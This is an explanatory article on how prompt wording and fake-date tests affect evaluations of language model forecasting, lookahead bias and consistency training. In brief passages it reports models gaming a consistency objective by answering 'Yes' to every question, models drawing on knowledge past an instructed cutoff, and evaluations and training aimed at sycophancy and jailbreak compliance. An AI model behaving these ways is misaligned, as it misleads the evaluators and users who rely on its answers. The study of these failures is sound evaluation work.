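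In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much greater sensitivity to wording. They reworded problems from three benchmarks about twenty times each and tested eight open-weight models on them. In the worst case, a problem counts as solved only if the model answers the original and every rewording correctly. In the best case, one correct answer is enough. The average gap between worst-case and best-case scores was 74.7 percentage points. On a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best.

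These extremes are a poor guide to the score Phi-4 would get with another reasonable wording. A model with a 95% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, would answer all 21 versions of a problem correctly only 34% of the time, and at least one version almost always. The gap between its best and worst cases would be about 66 points, even though it would score around 95% with any one wording of each problem. The worst case is useful to someone who needs the right answer however a user words the question, but it gets lower as researchers add rewordings.

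Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lost more correct answers than they gained, while weak models often gained more than they lost. Much of this difference follows from the models' starting scores, because a model that scores 93% can gain at most seven points but can lose up to 93.

Some of the rewordings may have changed the problems. Language models wrote the rewordings, checked that the correct answer was still the same and marked the responses, and no person validated their judgements. The average share of problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one other was 45.9%. Using different models for the writing, checking and marking reduced it to as little as 34.0%. The most damaging change, which split a problem into a series of smaller questions, turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones. In the published example, which asks about the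 thickness of four books, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The excerpt of the reworded problem contains only questions, and Phi-4 was right if the full version also left out the measurements.

Stricter paraphrases produce smaller changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and judged that 92–98% of them, depending on the benchmark, had the same meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 94.0% on the original wording of the school mathematics problems and 89.7% on average over all the wordings.

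Individual results changed much more. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. Answers to factual questions could be marked correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. Even so, the study supports the pattern in the human check by Hua and colleagues, in which the average stayed stable while many individual answers changed.

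Rewording may also affect alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as dishonesty or flattery. In a five-day project in 2026, a small team reworded seven prompts from three such evaluations in 26 ways and tested 14 models. Most of the results were too noisy to show a clear pattern. In the flattery evaluation, rewording changed almost all the models' scores by more than repeating the original prompt did, but this was less clear in the honesty and persuasion evaluations. The project used so few prompts, and ran each rewording only four times, that it is weak evidence about alignment evaluations in general. Larger studies should still copy its comparison with repeated runs of the original prompt.

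### Are people equally sensitive?

People's answers also depend on wording, so not every reaction to a prompt is a defect specific to language models. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open-weight models the same instructions for rating how offensive a text was and identifying the emotion in it. Each task had ten versions of the instructions, and each person saw only one version per task.

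The distance between the answers to each version and the answers to the original instructions averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models, where zero means the two distributions are the same. People were probably not more sensitive than the models, because each item had only ten human answers, compared with a hundred from each model, and small samples differ more by chance. The distance varied much less between versions for people (standard deviation 0.03) than for the models (0.14), which suggests that the particular change in the instructions mattered less to people.

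Changing the available labels clearly affected both people and models, which is reasonable because different labels can change the question. Typing errors and the order of the labels affected people less than models. Still, reversing the order significantly changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and a typing error in the labels changed their judgements of emotion.

Testing a prompt change on people can help a researcher decide whether the change is irrelevant. This would be difficult with a fake date, because an economist who sees the figures for November 2008 can't forget the financial crisis any more than a language model can.

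### Is the fault in the model or the measurement?

Rigid scoring and vague prompts account for much of the largest effects in the older studies, so those effects are a poor guide to how a capable model responds to a clear prompt when someone reads its answers properly. But individual answers still change under better scoring, so some of the sensitivity comes from the models themselves.

Experiments that change the model but not the measurement support this. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained four models on several wordings of each instruction. Each wording requires slightly different adjustments to the weights, and for 57% of the weights at least two wordings required changes in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these changes, so they partly cancel out. Sadrieh developed methods that resolve the conflicts, for example by averaging only the changes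 in the majority direction. In models where training could adjust all the weights, these methods nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy.

Sadrieh also found that 54% of the variation in results for individual questions came from the particular combination of question and wording. A wording that helps on one question may hurt on another, so researchers cannot remove the problem by searching for the best prompt.

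In a backtest, a failed test matters most when the changes in the answers are consistently related to the outcomes. If rewording a question makes some forecasts better and others worse, the effects will partly cancel out over many questions, and the main result will be a less precise score. The effects of knowledge of what happened do not cancel out, because it tends to move each forecast towards the outcome. A modest gap in a fake date test can therefore be more serious than a larger gap between two paraphrases.

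A researcher can look for such a pattern in her existing forecasts by counting the dates on which the real-date forecasts were closer to the outcome than the fake-date ones. If this happens on about half the dates, the model's reaction to the date probably does little to improve its score. If it happens on nearly all of them, the real date is probably giving the model useful knowledge about the period, although the count cannot show whether that knowledge concerns the outcomes or only the circumstances at the time.

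## Why does passing not prove that bias is absent?

Eliseev and Seleznev treat a pass in a fake date test as some evidence against bias but not as proof that it is absent, because a biased model can also give matching forecasts. All three models in their study failed, so the ways the two describe for a biased model to pass are still hypothetical.

### How can a biased model pass?

A model can pass the test if the same leak affects both forecasts. Few other quarters probably had the same interest rate, growth and inflation as November 2008, so a model that has memorized economic data might recognize the figures even in a prompt dated February 2030. It might then recall that the Fed cut its rate to zero and forecast a rate near zero under both dates. The distributions would match even though both forecasts came from memory. The experiments show no sign of this, since the printed fake-date answers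 for that quarter were 2.5% or higher. A researcher can check for it by giving the model the three figures without a date and asking which quarter they describe.

A model can also apply a later cutoff than the prompt sets. In test I for November 2008, the prompt forbids knowledge from after November 2005. If the model applies the cutoff a year late, both forecasts draw on the same extra year of old news and may well match. In the backtest, where the cutoff is November 2008, the same error would give the model the November 2009 interest rate, which is what it has to forecast. Test II might reveal the problem through a mismatch between its forecasts, because its real-date prompt has the same cutoff as the backtest. But after a pass in test I, the researcher assumes that the model follows the cutoff, so she would wrongly attribute the mismatch to context bias.

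A biased model can pass if its errors under the real and fake dates happen to be equal. Suppose a model without forbidden knowledge would forecast a rate of 2% from the November 2008 figures. With the real date, training data about the crisis lowers the forecast to 1%. With the fake date, the crisis has no effect, but training data about the low rates of most of the 2010s also lowers the forecast to 1%. Such a coincidence is plausible on one date, particularly if the researcher compares only the means, but it is very unlikely to make the whole distributions match on all eighty dates.

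A test can detect a bias only if the bias's effect depends on the part of the prompt that the test changes. For example, the phrase "lower bound" in a prompt dated 2005 could lead a model to expect very low rates, because the Fed did not use a range until its rate had fallen almost to zero. A test that changes only the date would miss this effect if the phrase lowered the forecasts equally under both dates. Replacing "lower bound" with "target" might reveal it.

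A biased model can also pass simply because the sample is too small.

Some forecasters pass because they ignore the question. One that gives every event a 50% chance passes every paraphrase and negation check, and it also satisfies a rule that Paleka and colleagues call expected evidence:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

If A is a recession and B is a rise in oil prices, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, as the rule requires. This forecaster has no lookahead bias, but it also has no skill.

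### Consistent answers that are wrong

In the gene experiment, Riasat compared each model's answers with those of a standard statistical program and with the model's own answers on other runs. Riasat measured agreement as the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no genes in common. The table shows the results for the task of choosing twenty genes of borderline significance and for the two wordings of a similar task.

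| Model | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the program | Agreement between two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

All three models were perfectly repeatable, but only Gemini chose the right genes. For two lists of twenty, a score of 0.14 means about five genes in common. The wording test would have ranked the models in reverse order of accuracy, with Claude first and Gemini last. The study covers a single dataset, and the wordings differed in emphasis, which gave Gemini some reason to change its answer. The study shows that a model can be completely consistent and still completely wrong, though it doesn't show that consistent models are usually less accurate.

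### Does making forecasts consistent make them accurate?

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, so they tested whether making one model's forecasts more consistent would improve them. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, writes a related question for each original one, such as its negation, and asks the model both. It then replaces the original forecast with the consistent one that their imaginary trader would choose. If the two answers imply probabilities of 50% and 60%, the new forecast is about 55%. The program can repeat the procedure on its adjusted forecasts.

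The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on questions written from news articles. Each adjustment ran for four rounds. The fourth column shows the profit a trader could guarantee, averaged over all ten consistency rules.

| Rule used to adjust the forecasts | Failed negation checks | Failed paraphrase checks | Average profit, ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
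| None | 43% | 27% | 3.0 cents | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 4.6 cents | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 2.6 cents | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 3.1 cents | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 53% | 18% | 1.7 cents | 0.173 |

Adjusting for negation greatly reduced failures on negation checks but made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent overall. The failure rate on the rule that limits the chance of two events both happening rose from 20% to 65%. A researcher who ran only negation checks would have concluded that the forecasts had improved.

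Adjusting for paraphrases or expected evidence made the forecasts slightly more accurate. Averaging over paraphrases may help by removing some random variation, whereas the negation adjustment uses the model's answers to negated questions, which may be worse than its answers to the originals. The paraphrase and expected evidence adjustments were also the only two that reduced the average profit over all ten rules, so consistency across many rules may be a better sign of accuracy than consistency on one. However, four adjustments to one model are too few to establish this. Using all ten rules would have taken 49 requests per question, and four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question.

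### What happens when the test becomes a training target?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming for it. Paleka and colleagues warn that this could happen to their consistency checks if developers trained models to pass them, because a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report an extreme case in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, which studies MedGemma, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. Rewording a yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray changed the model's answer in 14.6% of cases. When they trained the model only to treat paraphrases alike, it learned to answer "Yes" to every question. It would have passed any paraphrase test, but its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the share of questions whose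 correct answer was yes. Training it for correct answers as well as consistency reduced the changed answers to 4.4% and kept accuracy at 82.3%.

That remedy can cause a problem in forecasting, because a developer can reward correct forecasts only on questions whose outcomes are known. The training may therefore teach the model the same outcomes it has to forecast in a later backtest.

Rewarding a model for giving consistent answers causes a similar problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most common answer among a model's responses trains the model to always give the answer that was most likely before training, whether or not it is right. If 60% of a model's answers predict a rate cut, this training pushes the share towards 100%, and the forecast distribution no longer reflects the model's uncertainty.

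A large enough additional reward for varied answers can prevent the collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) predicted the necessary size for a small Qwen model answering multiple-choice questions. Every run collapsed with the reward at 0.8 times the predicted size, and none did at about 1.2 times. In some settings, recovering from collapse required a larger reward than preventing it.

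Consistency training can still be useful. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same with and without irrelevant additions to the prompt, such as a leading question. The model became less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or comply with a disguised harmful request. One of their methods trains the model to repeat the answer it originally gave to the plain prompt, so the model could not meet the training objective by giving every question the same answer.

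Training may make a model less sensitive only to the kind of prompt change used in training. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four training methods on two small models, with 2 and 8 billion weights. The training prompts contained hints such as "I believe the answer is B", always placed before the question. When the test prompts also began with the hint, every method removed at least 80% of the errors that wrong hints caused. When the hint came after the answer options, two of the methods removed only 14–28%. Sadrieh found a similar limit with another method, which made two Llama models' answers more consistent across the wordings used in training but lost its advantage on new tasks and wordings.

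Training for consistency can strengthen an existing fault. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be self-consistent but acknowledges that this can make them agree more with users. Gupta and colleagues report that Africa and Mani found this effect in models that were already too agreeable.

A researcher can cause the same problem without training the model. Suppose she tries twenty versions of the cutoff instruction on the same dates and keeps the one that passes the fake date test. The chosen version may work better than the others, or it may have passed by luck. She should test it again on dates she did not use to choose it.

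### Which changes should move the forecast?

A positive control is a change that should affect the answer, as in a directional expectation test. For example, the researcher can change inflation from 3.5% to 9% in the May 2005 prompt and leave everything else the same. The interest rate forecast should rise. If it doesn't, the model may have passed the fake date test only because its forecasts don't depend on the statistics.

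This change is worth making under both dates. A figure of 9% contradicts what the model may remember about April 2005, so the model may give the figure less weight under the real date than under the fake one, for which it has no such memory. If the forecast rises much more under the fake date, the model may be relying on its memory of 2005 despite the instruction, even if the original forecasts matched.

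Before Gupta and colleagues' experiment, evaluations of the four training methods used only hints that named a wrong answer, so they could not show whether the models had learned to judge hints or just to ignore them. Gupta and colleagues added a positive control, hints that named the correct answer, and found that these lost about as much influence as the wrong ones.

In the same study, one trained model answered D to 54% of questions that contained no hint. A model that always answers D seems to resist every hint that names another letter. Under a stricter count that corrected for this preference, the training had removed only 18% of the errors caused by hints placed just after the answer options.

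A forecasting model has to respond to relevant evidence, such as a statement from a central bank's governor, so a model that learned to ignore every addition to the prompt would forecast poorly. Ignoring all of users' guesses may still be sensible if those guesses are usually worthless.

A researcher can also check the test by planting a leak. She adds a sentence to the real-date prompt for November 2008 that gives the Fed's rate a year later, and tells the model it may use that information. If the test does not detect the resulting change, it is unlikely to detect a subtler leak. She can make the sentence gradually vaguer to see how strong a leak must be for the test to detect it. This shows only how well the test detects leaks that affect one date, because the forecasts would probably match if she added the sentence to both prompts.

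### How much is a pass worth?

The value of a pass depends on how often the test catches a biased model and how often it raises a false alarm. Let p be the probability of bias before the test, c the share of biased models that fail, and f the share of unbiased models that fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is biased after it passes is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 100 of 200 models are biased, and that a test wrongly flags 20% of the unbiased ones, so 80 unbiased models pass. If the test catches 90% of the biased models, the other 10 also pass, and 10 of the 90 models that pass (11%) are biased. If it catches only half of the biased models, 50 of the 130 models that pass (38%) are biased. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones for the fake date tests.

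| Probability of bias before the test | After a pass, if the test catches 90% | After a pass, if it catches 50% | After a pass, if it catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 38% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 71% | 80% |

In the last column, biased and unbiased models fail equally often, so the result provides no information about bias. The second row may be more realistic for backtests that rely on a cutoff instruction, given the evidence that such instructions let later information through. If the probability of bias starts at 80%, it is still above 50% after the model passes a test that catches half of biased models.

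### When do several tests help?

A second test helps most if it catches biased models that the first one misses. Suppose two tests each catch half of biased models and wrongly flag 20% of unbiased ones, and their results are independent within each group. Among 100 biased and 100 unbiased models, 25 biased and 64 unbiased ones pass both tests. A model that passes both then has a 25/89, or 28%, probability of being biased, compared with 38% after passing one. But if both tests fail exactly the same models, the probability stays at 38% after the second pass.

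Running the fake date test with 2030 and again with 2032 is close to repeating the same test, because a model that recognizes the figures from November 2008 will probably pass both times. Paraphrase and negation checks seem to differ more from each other, but the forecaster that always answers 50% passes both. A model that remembers every outcome satisfies all ten consistency rules, so even applying all of them would not detect memorization.

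The recall test developed by Gao and colleagues is a better companion to the fake date tests because it compares forecasts with outcomes instead of with each other. If a model recognizes some quarters from their figures and recalls what followed, its forecasts may match under the two dates but be unusually accurate for those quarters, which the recall test could detect. The recall test can miss a model that recalls all outcomes about equally well, but a fake date test could still catch it if changing the date kept the model from recognizing the figures. A model that recognized every quarter from its figures and recalled every outcome equally well could pass both tests.

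## How can forecasts be evaluated after a failed test?

A researcher whose backtest fails a fake date test still needs a way to measure how well the model forecasts. The options address the two biases to different degrees.

| Option | Effect on knowledge of outcomes | Effect on extra knowledge of past circumstances | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live evaluation | Removes it | Removes the advantage | Long waits and few outcomes |
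| Models trained only on text up to a date | Removes it | Removes most of the advantage | Only small models exist so far |
| Subtracting memory while the model answers | Reduces it | Unclear | Access to the model's token scores, and more computing |
| Better cutoff instructions | May reduce it | None | A slightly longer prompt |
| Scoring the fake-date forecasts | Removes it if the model obeys the cutoff | May remove the advantage | More assumptions to check |

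### Waiting for the outcomes

A live evaluation uses questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. It also avoids context bias, because the model has only as much information about current circumstances as it would in ordinary use that day.

The model can also search the web safely. In a backtest, a search tool could supply missing context, but Paleka and colleagues found that date limits on searches are unreliable. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages from January to September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

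In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMacroEval, a live evaluation on sixteen American economic indicators. Four models with web search estimated each figure every hour until its official release, with releases running from December 2025 to early May 2026. They mainly compared the models' estimates with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate from a survey of professional economists.

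The researchers weighted each indicator by how strongly surprises in it had moved share prices in the past. They converted each model's estimate into a predicted market movement and compared it with the actual movement around the release. The consensus always predicts no movement, because a surprise means a departure from the consensus. The score is

(E_c − E_m) / (E_c + E_m)

where E_m is the sum of the model's squared errors and E_c is the same sum for the consensus. A score of zero is a tie. Other influences also move share prices, so even a perfect estimate of every figure would score below 1. If surprises explained a tenth of the variation in these movements, it would score only about 0.05.

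GPT-5 scored +0.004, statistically tied with the consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models scored somewhat lower. The models were generally better at production and housing than at inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

A model that fails a backtest may therefore still have real skill. The larger Qwen3 model, which has 235 billion weights like the one that failed the fake date tests, did better than the consensus on housing. But it was estimating figures for a period that was ending or had just ended, with help from the web, so its result is little evidence of how well it would forecast inflation a year ahead from three statistics.

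### How good are the best AI forecasters?

The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals also beat every individual bot.

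These results are for the best systems. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so a researcher can't assume that a model with a simple prompt will do as well as the best systems.

Other live contests have produced similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that a bot was leading the Summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with people with exceptional forecasting records on the institute's own live benchmark.

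Live results can still mislead if the model has access to other people's forecasts. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of comparisons, so a program that repeated the price would have been hard to beat. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast. In LiveMacroEval, Zhao and colleagues ran three checks for copying and found no evidence of it.

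### What does a live evaluation cost?

The main drawback is the time required. Suppose one model's average error is 0.1 percentage points smaller than another's, and the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across outcomes. A researcher would need about 196 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. One quarterly statistic would take 49 years to provide them. Sixteen monthly statistics would take about a year, or longer if they tend to move together.

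Asking a model for forecasts more often does not provide more outcomes to check them against. Zhao and colleagues placed simulated one-dollar bets every hour based on each model's latest estimate. GPT-5's estimates for one release of economic growth data led to 1,423 bets, but the same official figure settled them all, so they are much weaker evidence than bets on 1,423 separate outcomes.

Developers may also replace a model before its results arrive. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 when the LiveMacroEval results for GPT-5 appeared in August 2026. Forecasts a year ahead can't be scored for at least a year.

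A single contest can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of questions whose answers mostly depend on who wins an election. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain has a good chance of finishing first, while a more careful forecaster finishes in the middle. Evaluating the models over several separate periods makes this strategy less likely to succeed.

Differences in how recent the training data are can also complicate comparisons between models. The AI company FutureSearch notes that Claude Opus 5's training data extend closer to the dates of the benchmark questions than some rivals' data do. This may help the model search the news more effectively without knowing any outcomes, which is a form of the recency effect that Zhang and Stadie measured.

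### Models that have never seen the future

Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date can be backtested on later events without waiting for new outcomes. For DatedGPT, Yan and colleagues selected web pages by the date a program collected them, so a page could not contain anything written later. They also had to teach the models to follow instructions, and a modern model writing the training examples might have introduced later knowledge. To prevent this, they allowed each example to contain only words from its source document and common connecting words.

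The models classified 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral news for a company's shares. In the clean backtest, the version from the year before classified each year's headlines. In the biased backtest, the 2024 version classified all of them.

| Measure | Clean backtest | Biased backtest |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in next-day return for a one-standard-deviation better verdict | 0.283 points | 0.330 points |
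| Sharpe ratio (average return relative to its variability) | 3.20 | 3.65 |

Knowledge of the future seems to have raised the Sharpe ratio by about 14%. To test the advantage formally, Yan and colleagues estimated

next-day return = β₁ × clean verdict + β₂ × (biased verdict − clean verdict) + other terms

The other terms adjust for the company and the date. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the verdicts was associated with a return 0.264 points higher, which the paper calls the lookahead premium.

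But β₂ can be positive without lookahead bias. Each verdict is an imperfect judgement of a headline, so a second model's verdict can add information even if neither model's training data includes the outcome. Comparing two versions whose training data both end before the headlines would show how much of the premium comes from adding a second verdict. The 2024 version was also trained on legitimate background information that the clean version lacks. For a headline from December 2019, the clean version is missing at least eleven months of earlier news.

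Each version of DatedGPT took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, but is still far too small for its scores to stand in for a leading model's.

### Subtracting the memory

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to weaken a model's memory of outcomes while it answers. Their method, FinCAD, uses the raw scores, called logits, that a model gives to possible next tokens before the software converts them into probabilities. The software runs the model on two prompts. One contains the financial data, and the other leaves the data out and encourages the model to recall what happened. FinCAD then combines the scores:

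adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Here α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the choice is between "buy" and "sell", and "buy" scores 2 points higher when the model is given the data, which gives it a probability of 88%. If "buy" scores 3 points higher from memory and α is 1, its adjusted lead is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 point, and its probability falls to 73%.

The formula exaggerates any difference between the two sets of scores, so its result may not match what the model would have answered without its memory. For example, if "buy" scored only 1 point higher from memory, its adjusted lead would be 3 points and its probability would rise to 95%, even though the memory also favoured buying.

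FinCAD sets α separately for each company and date. It has the model complete a sentence about whether the company's share price rose or fell after that date, and measures the model's confidence in its answer. The correction applies only if the model is more confident than it usually is about that company. This is meant to distinguish memory of a particular outcome from a general belief that, say, Nvidia is a strong company.

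To see whether the correction made backtests more useful, Li and colleagues ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios when trading an S&P 500 fund. They measured the correlation between the rankings for 2010–2020, which the training data covered, and the ranking for 2025, which came after every model's stated cutoff. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical.

| Method used in the 2010–2020 backtest | Rank correlation with 2025 |
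|---|---|
| No correction | 0.779 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |
| Masking names | 0.547 |
| Stricter instruction not to look ahead | 0.482 |

These are averages over all 330 possible groups of seven models. The uncorrected backtest ranked the models fairly well, and the two simpler remedies made the ranking worse.

FinCAD's improvement depends on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which ranked second in the uncorrected backtest but seventh in 2025. FinCAD lowered its backtest rank to fifth. For the other ten models, the published Sharpe ratios give a correlation between the backtest and 2025 of about 0.94 without FinCAD and 0.89 with it. The experiment also used only one fund, one later year and one run of each model, so it is weak evidence that FinCAD generally improves rankings.

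The size of the correction is also hard to judge. In a separate test on Nvidia shares from 2010 to 2020, Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1.089 million without FinCAD and $237,000 with it. Nobody knows what the model would have earned without its memory, so FinCAD may have removed too much or too little.

The method requires access to token scores and runs the model an extra time for every token. Li and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. A fixed version of the correction changed average accuracy on general tests by less than three points for four of five models, but one model lost 21.3 points on school mathematics.

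### Better cutoff instructions

An easier option is to improve the instruction. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds two short steps before the answer. In Self-Recall, the model states its cutoff date in its own words. In Question-Recall, it then lists relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years.

The table shows success rates on counterfactual questions, such as the question of when people in 2018 expected the Tokyo Olympics to take place. The researchers kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff, so the rates can't be compared with those from the earlier study of these questions.

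| Model | Plain instruction | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The recall steps helped all three models, but even in the best result, about 30% of the answers were wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o much worse. Asai and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff.

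They also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The recall steps raised the average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "no", so a model that had only become more inclined to say "no" would also have improved. Adding events from before the cutoff, where the correct answer is "yes", would have helped check for this.

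None of these tasks involves forecasting an unknown quantity. A researcher could add the recall steps to a backtest prompt, but would need to run the fake date tests again to see whether the steps help.

### Could the fake-date forecasts measure accuracy?

Eliseev and Seleznev suggest that the fake-date forecasts from test II might serve as a backtest. The researcher would relabel the statistics from November 2008 as 2030, give them to the model, and compare its forecast with what happened by November 2009. If the model forecast an interest rate of 2.5%, the error would be 2.5 percentage points, because the Fed's rate was zero.

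The model contains no information about 2031 and no detailed information about 2030. If it also follows the cutoff instruction, its forecast should be free of lookahead bias and may be free of context bias. The researcher could then evaluate forecasts against eighty past outcomes without waiting for new ones.

Eliseev and Seleznev did not calculate accuracy this way, for two reasons. They require a model to pass test I first, and all three models failed. They also think researchers need further tests for other biases, such as the one that arises when a model recognises a past quarter from its figures.

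The method would be most useful for a model that passed test I and failed test II. If a model passed both, its real-date and fake-date forecasts would be about the same, so scoring the fake-date ones would add little.

Even without bias, the score would measure only how well the model forecasts from three statistics. With web search next year, the model will have far more information and may do better. A researcher could check the method on figures published after the model's release. She would have the model make ordinary live forecasts, then give it the same statistics labeled with a distant date and compare the average errors.

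### A procedure for evaluators

A researcher can add a prompt sensitivity test to a backtest in five steps.

1. State which part of the prompt should not matter, such as the current date in test I, and why.
2. Check that assumption separately for every new prompt and model. For a fake date test, set the cutoff near the model's release and compare several future dates. If the forecasts vary with the season, change only the year. Include a positive control.
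3. Fix the number of answers per prompt, the significance threshold and the tolerance before seeing any results. With eighty dates and a Bonferroni correction, each permutation test needs at least 1,599 shuffles, because fewer cannot produce a p-value as low as 0.05/80.
4. Run the test on the exact prompt, model version and settings that the backtest uses, and change only the dates that the test requires.
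5. Report the result beside the accuracy score, whether the model passes or fails. For example: "The average error was 0.4 points on eighty past dates. Changing the date to 2030 moved the forecasts by 0.5 points on average, against a tolerance of 0.1. In live use, the average error was 0.7 points on twelve outcomes."
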